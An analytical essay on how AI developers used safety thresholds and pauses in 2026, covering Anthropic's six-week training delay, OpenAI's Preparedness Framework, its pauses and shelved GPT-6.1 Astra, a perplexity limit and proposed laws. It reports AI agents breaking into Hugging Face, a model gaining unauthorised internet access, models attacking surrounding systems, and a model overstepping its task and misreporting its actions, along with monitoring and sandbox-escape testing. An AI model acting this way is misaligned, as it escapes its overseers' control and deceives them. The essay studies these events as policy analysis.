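On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the decision, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had decided the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

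This delay looks much like what the old policy promised, since training had to wait because the safeguards were not ready. But no published threshold triggered it, and Anthropic has not published a condition for ending it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Its author takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay before METR published its findings.

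Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's estimate is right, about as much progress now happens in six weeks as happened in twelve a year or two earlier. However, the delay applies only to starting to train a new model, and Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a global index added the company that day, so funds that track the index had to buy shares.

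Amodei also announced a rule that is much closer to a trigger-action plan. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The company can't easily overlook the trigger, and the date the wait ends is fixed in advance. The wait presumably gives staff time to examine a model before it helps to build the next one. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic decides which research qualifies, although the same work can make a model both safer and more capable.

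## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, both times before Anthropic announced its six-week delay. OpenAI had first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework shaped how OpenAI released its strongest model, but it had much less influence on the pauses.

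### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied throughout these events. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves the AI itself. The cybersecurity thresholds were the ones that mattered in the summer of 2026.

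| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws | Find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal |
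| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development; have safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Each automated test has a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, weighs the model's result with the other evidence and recommends what to do. The company's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A high score therefore prompts a judgement about how to respond, which is how the Queensland inquiry thought the lake levels at Wivenhoe should have worked.

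The judgement depends on words such as "many" and "hardened", which two experts could easily apply differently. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also raised the concern that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work, which the High threshold could miss.

The framework also has an escape clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's clause, as widened in 2024, did not require it to stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke its clause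 when it announced its decisions in August and September.

### Specified, or shown to work?

Taken literally, the Critical rule lets development continue once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it has not put them in place. Under a similar rule, the care home's residents could return once the owner had worked out how high a flood wall should be, before anyone built it.

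Other passages in the framework set stricter requirements. Even if OpenAI has no plans to release a Critical model, it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". The advisory group must see evidence of how well the safeguards work, and it must be confident in them before it recommends release. So a specification is enough to lift the halt, but development can continue only if the safeguards are effective. The framework is less clear about who checks this during development, because the options it lists for the advisory group all concern a proposed release. It also refers readers to an appendix for the High standard but not for the Critical one.

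OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would probably fill this gap by updating the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

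The strict requirements suggest that OpenAI followed the more demanding reading in practice. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests that used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. In another test, models given a very hard task could attack surrounding systems instead of doing it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

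These results are evidence that the safeguards work, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another. But without a published Critical standard, outsiders could not tell which results should have counted or how good they had to be.

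### A year in two columns

The table separates decisions triggered by the framework's thresholds from those prompted by incidents or other worrying model behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | What the framework's thresholds set off | What incidents and worrying behaviour set off |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats a new model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | – |
| July | – | After an intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI stops many runs in which models can execute code or reach the internet |
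| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | – |
| 18 August | – | It announces a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | – | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and limits the strongest cyber functions to a group of testers | – |
| 3 September | It begins to release the model as GPT-6 Astra | – |
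| 20 September | – | It stops a training run after a further incident, and a wider pause begins |
| 28 September | – | News breaks that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 1 October | – | It resumes training |
| 5 November | It rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical and releases it to a few vetted customers | – |

OpenAI prepared for the February step in advance. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' success rate in capture-the-flag hacking contests had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and it had begun to plan and test as though each new model could be High. OpenAI also says it strengthened its defences with every release after February, so some of what Astra needed already existed by August.

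The uncertainty over Astra lasted 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September. Anthropic's similar uncertainty over biological weapons was still unresolved nine months after the company switched on its stronger protections. The cyber question was probably easier to settle because testers can run a hacking model against real software and see what it breaks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but the company distrusted the result because the model might have seen the answers in training. It then tested Astra on 20 newer flaws and had experts test it against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Evidence for a cyber threshold can therefore come close to the harm itself, even if people still argue about the word "many".

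### The August pause

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case.

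OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It presented the pause as the company's decision, named no person or committee, and didn't cite any rule that required it. It gave two reasons, the intrusion and the early signs that Astra might be Critical, so the framework may have contributed to the decision. The later post on Astra gives only the intrusion as the reason for the two-week pause.

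OpenAI used the two weeks to make its research systems more secure, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. It then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls. The largest run had to wait until 28 August, when the new requirements for its training environment were in place. OpenAI was still defining some of these conditions for restarting during the pause.

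One of the new measures is much closer to a trigger-action plan than anything in the Critical rule. Software now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

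This rule has a signal, an action, named teams and a deadline, and if the staff are still unsure at the deadline, they have to stop the run. Like the nurse at the care home, who does not have to ring the owner first, they can act without asking permission. A false alarm should only delay one run, so OpenAI can tolerate many of them. The monitoring is a bigger burden because it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

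### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI should have stopped the run about two hours sooner under the 30-minute rule. The alert may have had a lower priority, or the staff may have had good reasons to take longer. But the delay resembles the one on the night of the Kerr County flood, when the warning came early and the time was spent deciding how to respond.

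OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools, until it had taken further precautions. As in August, no published threshold required this, and the company made the decision itself. It did not say beforehand which precautions would be enough.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By that count, the pause began on the day of the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. It also tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down.

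OpenAI reported that it had found no way onto the internet that was both trivially easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be routes that take effort to use, or routes that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety again depends on how fast somebody acts on an alert. OpenAI's standard may be reasonable, since no computer system is perfectly sealed, but OpenAI published it after the training had restarted.

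The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

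### The release that didn't happen

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision followed internal tests, which found that the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify.

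GPT-6.1 Astra evidently had to meet some standard, but it is hard to say whether that standard came from the framework. The framework lists ways to show that a model won't cause harm by itself, and one is that the model reliably follows instructions. A successor to a Critical model would presumably need strong evidence of that kind, so the Critical rating may have raised the standard. But Jain spoke of a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment" and did not mention a threshold. The reports give neither a required score nor a condition that would end the hold.

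Even so, this is the decision that looks most like a company following an if-then commitment. OpenAI tested the model before release, got a bad result, and did not go ahead with the release. It had told customers little about the model beforehand, so it gave up less than a company that withdraws a product already on sale.

### A framework still being rewritten

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the company promised to go beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way.

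The most concrete result so far is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day the Journal reported the shelving. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power plants rely on similar documents. OpenAI now thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

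Under the Critical rule, work must stop only after someone finds that a model is dangerous. The new guidelines would instead stop work by default unless the developer could first explain why it is safe to continue. This avoids having to prove danger in the grey zone. The dispute would then be over whether the explanation is good enough, and the people judging it could be the ones who want the run to continue.

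The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The guidelines recommend an alert system that can pause a run automatically as well as call a member of staff. Automatic pausing would avoid a delay like the one on 20 September, but cause more interruptions.

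OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it gave a few initial customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding security flaws and ways to exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to give additional approved customers access over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and release, starting with containment during research.

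OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. These assessors could find out, for example, whether staff follow the 30-minute rule, though they work inside the company under OpenAI's protocols, which cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

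### Did the thresholds work?

The argument that they did rests on the order of events. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra 27 days before it began releasing the model. In between, it delayed parts of the work, tested its safeguards and decided to keep the strongest cyber functions from most customers. It had published a definition of a dangerous hacking ability in 2025, so it did not need to invent one in mid-August. GPT-6 Cyber went through a similar process two months later.

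The weakness is that OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, measured the model against it and judged the safeguards. It announced the Critical rating and the clearance for release together, and the rollout started two days later, so nobody outside the company had time to question the clearance first.

The evidence better supports the other reading, that OpenAI made its most expensive decisions without a plan. The thresholds measure what a model can do, but the July and September incidents involved models doing things OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had rated no model Critical at the time of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it says that Astra was not involved. Silicon Valley Bank was likewise well capitalised when it failed. Both organisations could correctly report where they stood against the published trigger and still be in trouble.

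The framework anticipated some of the danger. Its entry for High cyber ability warns that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. It also provides that if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether they are sufficient. The Hugging Face intrusion surely met that condition. But the framework sets no deadline for the review and does not require a pause, so OpenAI had to decide how much to stop and for how long.

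Improvising let OpenAI respond to events that its planners had not described and stop more than any of its rules required. It would be hard to write a threshold in advance for every way an agent might misbehave, but a trigger need not be so detailed. A rule could require all similar runs to pause after any unauthorised contact with an outside system, and to restart only when someone outside the team has checked the repairs. The restart condition matters as much as the trigger, because OpenAI's pauses had no stand-down rule, so it is difficult to say whether 11 days was long enough.

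Karnofsky doubted that a company would stop while its competitors carried on. OpenAI did so twice, though for days and weeks rather than the years he thought Anthropic might need. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI is calling for shared limits, arguing that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

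## Proposals for limits shared by all AI developers, and triggers in law

OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a disadvantage applies to any trigger that binds only one company, because the others can carry on. The cost-loss rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer finds that its new model could contribute to a disaster costing 100 units. Pausing alone costs it 4 units in lost customers and staff, and averts only a fifth of the expected loss, because its rivals soon build something similar. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 4/(0.2 × 100), or 20%. If all the leading developers pause together, none falls behind the others, so the cost might be 1 unit each, and the pause might avert four-fifths of the loss. Each developer, comparing its own cost with the loss averted, would then find the pause worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1/(0.8 ×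 100), or about 1%.

The figures are invented, but they show why a developer facing a 10% risk could reasonably refuse to stop alone and still want everybody to stop. A company that counted only its own losses, not the public's, would continue development for longer.

### The Seoul commitments

The first international attempt to deal with this let each company set its own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards could not keep the risks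 below the thresholds.

The signatories agreed that each would have a trigger, but not on where to set it. Each company chose its own thresholds and tested its own models, and nobody could penalise it for changing its mind.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, graded them against 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is accountable. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

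The weakest items were nearly the same across companies. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept and had no systematic way to look for risks they hadn't thought of. They also generally did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, so most frameworks lacked the trigger that the Seoul commitments seem to require.

SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, and 65 criteria chosen by another group would have produced different percentages. The graders also assessed documents, and a company's staff may do better or worse than its documents describe. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a threshold for pausing, so the finding about those thresholds depends less on the graders' judgement than the overall scores do.

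The gap between 35% and 52% is also a test of the theory on which Anthropic was founded. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it the "Race to the Top". The theory is that a responsible company attracts the best recruits, and its rivals copy its practices to compete for them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work for individual practices, but by late 2025 the companies had not copied many of one another's better ideas.

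### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that could apply to all AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most progress in AI comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and code, and that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, mainly draw out the intelligence that pretraining has produced. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict.

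A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, testers take text that it did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

Researchers also call this the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the test text continues with "the river rose", and each word is one token.

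| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| river | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| rose | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.84 |

The log-perplexity is 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better. A better model might have given "river" a probability of 0.4, and its log-perplexity would be 0.61.

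OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of the company's own code, which it kept out of the training data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what the company saw as the score fell:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | recent models | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
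| about 0.76 | a recent upgrade | answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | unknown |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%. That increase is small compared with the difference in ability between a chatbot and a system that can solve open problems in mathematics.

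Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of the progress required is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He wants an industry standard to set a first limit and the requirements for passing it, with more limits to follow.

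Pachocki's proposal has the main parts of a trigger-action plan. The score is the trigger, the action is to go no further, and the milestone is the stand-down rule. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, or say who would measure the score and what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### Would a perplexity limit work?

Perplexity would give more lead time than most tests of ability, because engineers can watch the log-perplexity fall during pretraining and stop at an agreed value. Testers can usually find out what a model can do only once it exists. Perplexity measurements are also hard to dispute, provided that everybody uses the same test text and divides it into tokens the same way.

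Pachocki acknowledges that in practice developers use different test sets and training data, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Differences in how models divide text into tokens can also have a large effect. Suppose that another company's model treats "the river" as a single token but gives the phrase "the river rose" the same probability as before, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%. Its average is then over two tokens instead of three, so its log-perplexity is 1.26 instead of 0.84. It predicts the text equally well but appears to be far from the limit.

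Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits it up. Microsoft has already published a comparable score, because OpenAI let it use the same test set and its model MAI-2 Base divides text the way OpenAI's models do. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Suleyman's announcement in full.

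Sharing the test set creates another problem, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score. This wouldn't help the developer get around a limit, since a lower score makes a model look more advanced, but it would make comparisons unreliable. If OpenAI keeps the set private, outsiders can't check its numbers. A neutral body could hold the text and run the test itself, much as examiners check banks' loans.

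A harder problem is that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and most of their improvement came from training after pretraining. Nearly all of that improvement would have happened without triggering a limit set just below GPT-4's score.

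A limit could even push more of the work into those later stages. A developer close to the limit could keep its pretraining unchanged and use its computing power for reinforcement learning, which the score doesn't measure. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second signal, which a workable standard would probably need.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either. Some of any text is inherently unpredictable, so the log-perplexity can't fall to zero. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. Without knowing the floor, planners can't tell how many more limits they will need or how far apart to put them.

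The score also does not show which abilities will appear next. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known that cybersecurity skills would emerge below 0.8, and that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever emerges between 0.68 and 0.70. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph comes partly from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

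Pachocki's limit is meant to make all developers stop at an agreed point until their monitoring has caught up. These objections don't rule it out, because that point doesn't have to be where models become dangerous. It can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as developers reach it before then. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around. Mowshowitz adds that companies could publish their scores before anyone works out how to compare them, because even one company's trend would show whether progress was speeding up.

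Pachocki thinks this could become urgent soon, because AI systems may find many basic improvements to pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep up.

### Who would agree?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Apart from Microsoft, which offered to share its scores but did not commit to a ceiling, no other large developer had publicly taken up the idea when these reports appeared. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative. He also suggests that Anthropic has stayed silent because it had just listed its shares and securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December.

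Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like collusion. Altman said in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before they start to reassure the public, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He is probably right about publishing scores or letting in auditors, which each company can do alone, but an agreed limit on all their models is closer to what competition law exists to prevent.

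### Amodei's proposed law

Dario Amodei's answer is to make the limits compulsory. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In the essay of 30 November he asks Congress for a law with five parts, covering only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

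- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
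- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. His own company, Anthropic, illustrates the difficulty. Its prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

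The fifth part comes closest to a shared capability threshold with an action attached. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power, which would restrict what goes into a model regardless of how safe the model is. But he proposes no threshold values, leaving them to a qualified agency. The agency would face the same difficulties as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own thresholds have led to a long period of uncertainty about biology and disputes over words such as "many". But it would have less to lose than the developers from finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

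The waiting period is more precise, since a fixed number of days needs little interpretation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction from running away. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out. The condition that starts it is still vague, since someone has to decide how much better a "much more capable" model must be. A developer could release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never trigger a wait. One remedy would be to compare each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period, so that small improvements add up.

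The wait could also reduce American developers' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei puts at no more than six to 12 months. In the worst case, a 90-day wait would delay progress by the full 90 days and use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the next model would bring another wait. Amodei wants Congress to tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). His slowdown therefore depends on these restrictions working at the same time.

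Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised the plan on two grounds. He called the regulator its single point of failure, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules for companies with large legal departments would let those companies write the rules and shut newcomers out. The second objection is less serious than the first, because the law would leave smaller developers alone until they approached the frontier. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had partly addressed the first by asking that the power to block models cover only four named risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

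Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even its best practice woefully inadequate. Amodei responds to calls for a halt by arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe that it couldn't, he writes, the company would stop.

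### How high to set the bar for a veto

Anthropic's own draft bill, which it was circulating in Washington that autumn, would make a veto much harder to use. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, there would have to be an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could then suspend the model, at the department's request.

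That design protects developers from the kind of regulator Le Pogam fears, but it gives up most of the lead time. By the time a threat is imminent, the model exists and may already be in use. The government would also have to prove danger, which nobody can do in the grey zone. The November essay proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer, whose model could not go past a threshold unless its safety had improved to match.

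The two also seem to differ on state law. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Other proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and a bill drafted by a group of senators.

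### The Altman–Brockman statement

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own post a few hours after Amodei's. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* summarises it. Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would have to show at each capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate. They warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Amodei, by contrast, thinks careful work can make the risks very small.

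They want shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but their post is less detailed than Amodei's, does not discuss government intervention and proposes no way to enforce the limits. Without enforcement, each company would still gain from a limit that the others kept, and would have to trust that they were keeping it.

### What existing law triggers

The laws already in force mostly base their triggers on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about 116. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so the trigger leaves plenty of lead time and little room for dispute.

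| Instrument | Line | What crossing it compels | Report or protective act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | Both, though the Act does not say which safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | Risk levels that the company defines | Going ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Protective act, on the company's own finding |
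| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, which the company must follow; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report; a protective act only if the framework promises one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | As in California |
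| White House Accord | No legally binding line | Nothing that a court could enforce | Neither |

Computing power is a crude proxy for danger. If better algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model trained just under a fixed threshold after two years will be as capable as one that would have needed nine times as many operations when the threshold was set. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, preferred perplexity because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. The threshold also catches harmless models. The burden is small when crossing it triggers only a form and some tests, and a developer in the EU can argue that the presumption should not apply to its model.

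The European rules come closest to forcing developers to take protective measures. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and to fine developers that refuse. But the Commission decides case by case, so the only fixed trigger is the one for documentation and testing. The Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign, does tie an action to a threshold, but it lets the company set the threshold and do the measuring.

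California's law makes a company's voluntary framework enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can also rewrite the rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had applied to Anthropic's old promise to pause, it would have bound the company only until the company withdrew the promise. Such a law could reward vague promises, as the Wivenhoe appeal did, because a developer that commits to less is less likely to break its own rules.

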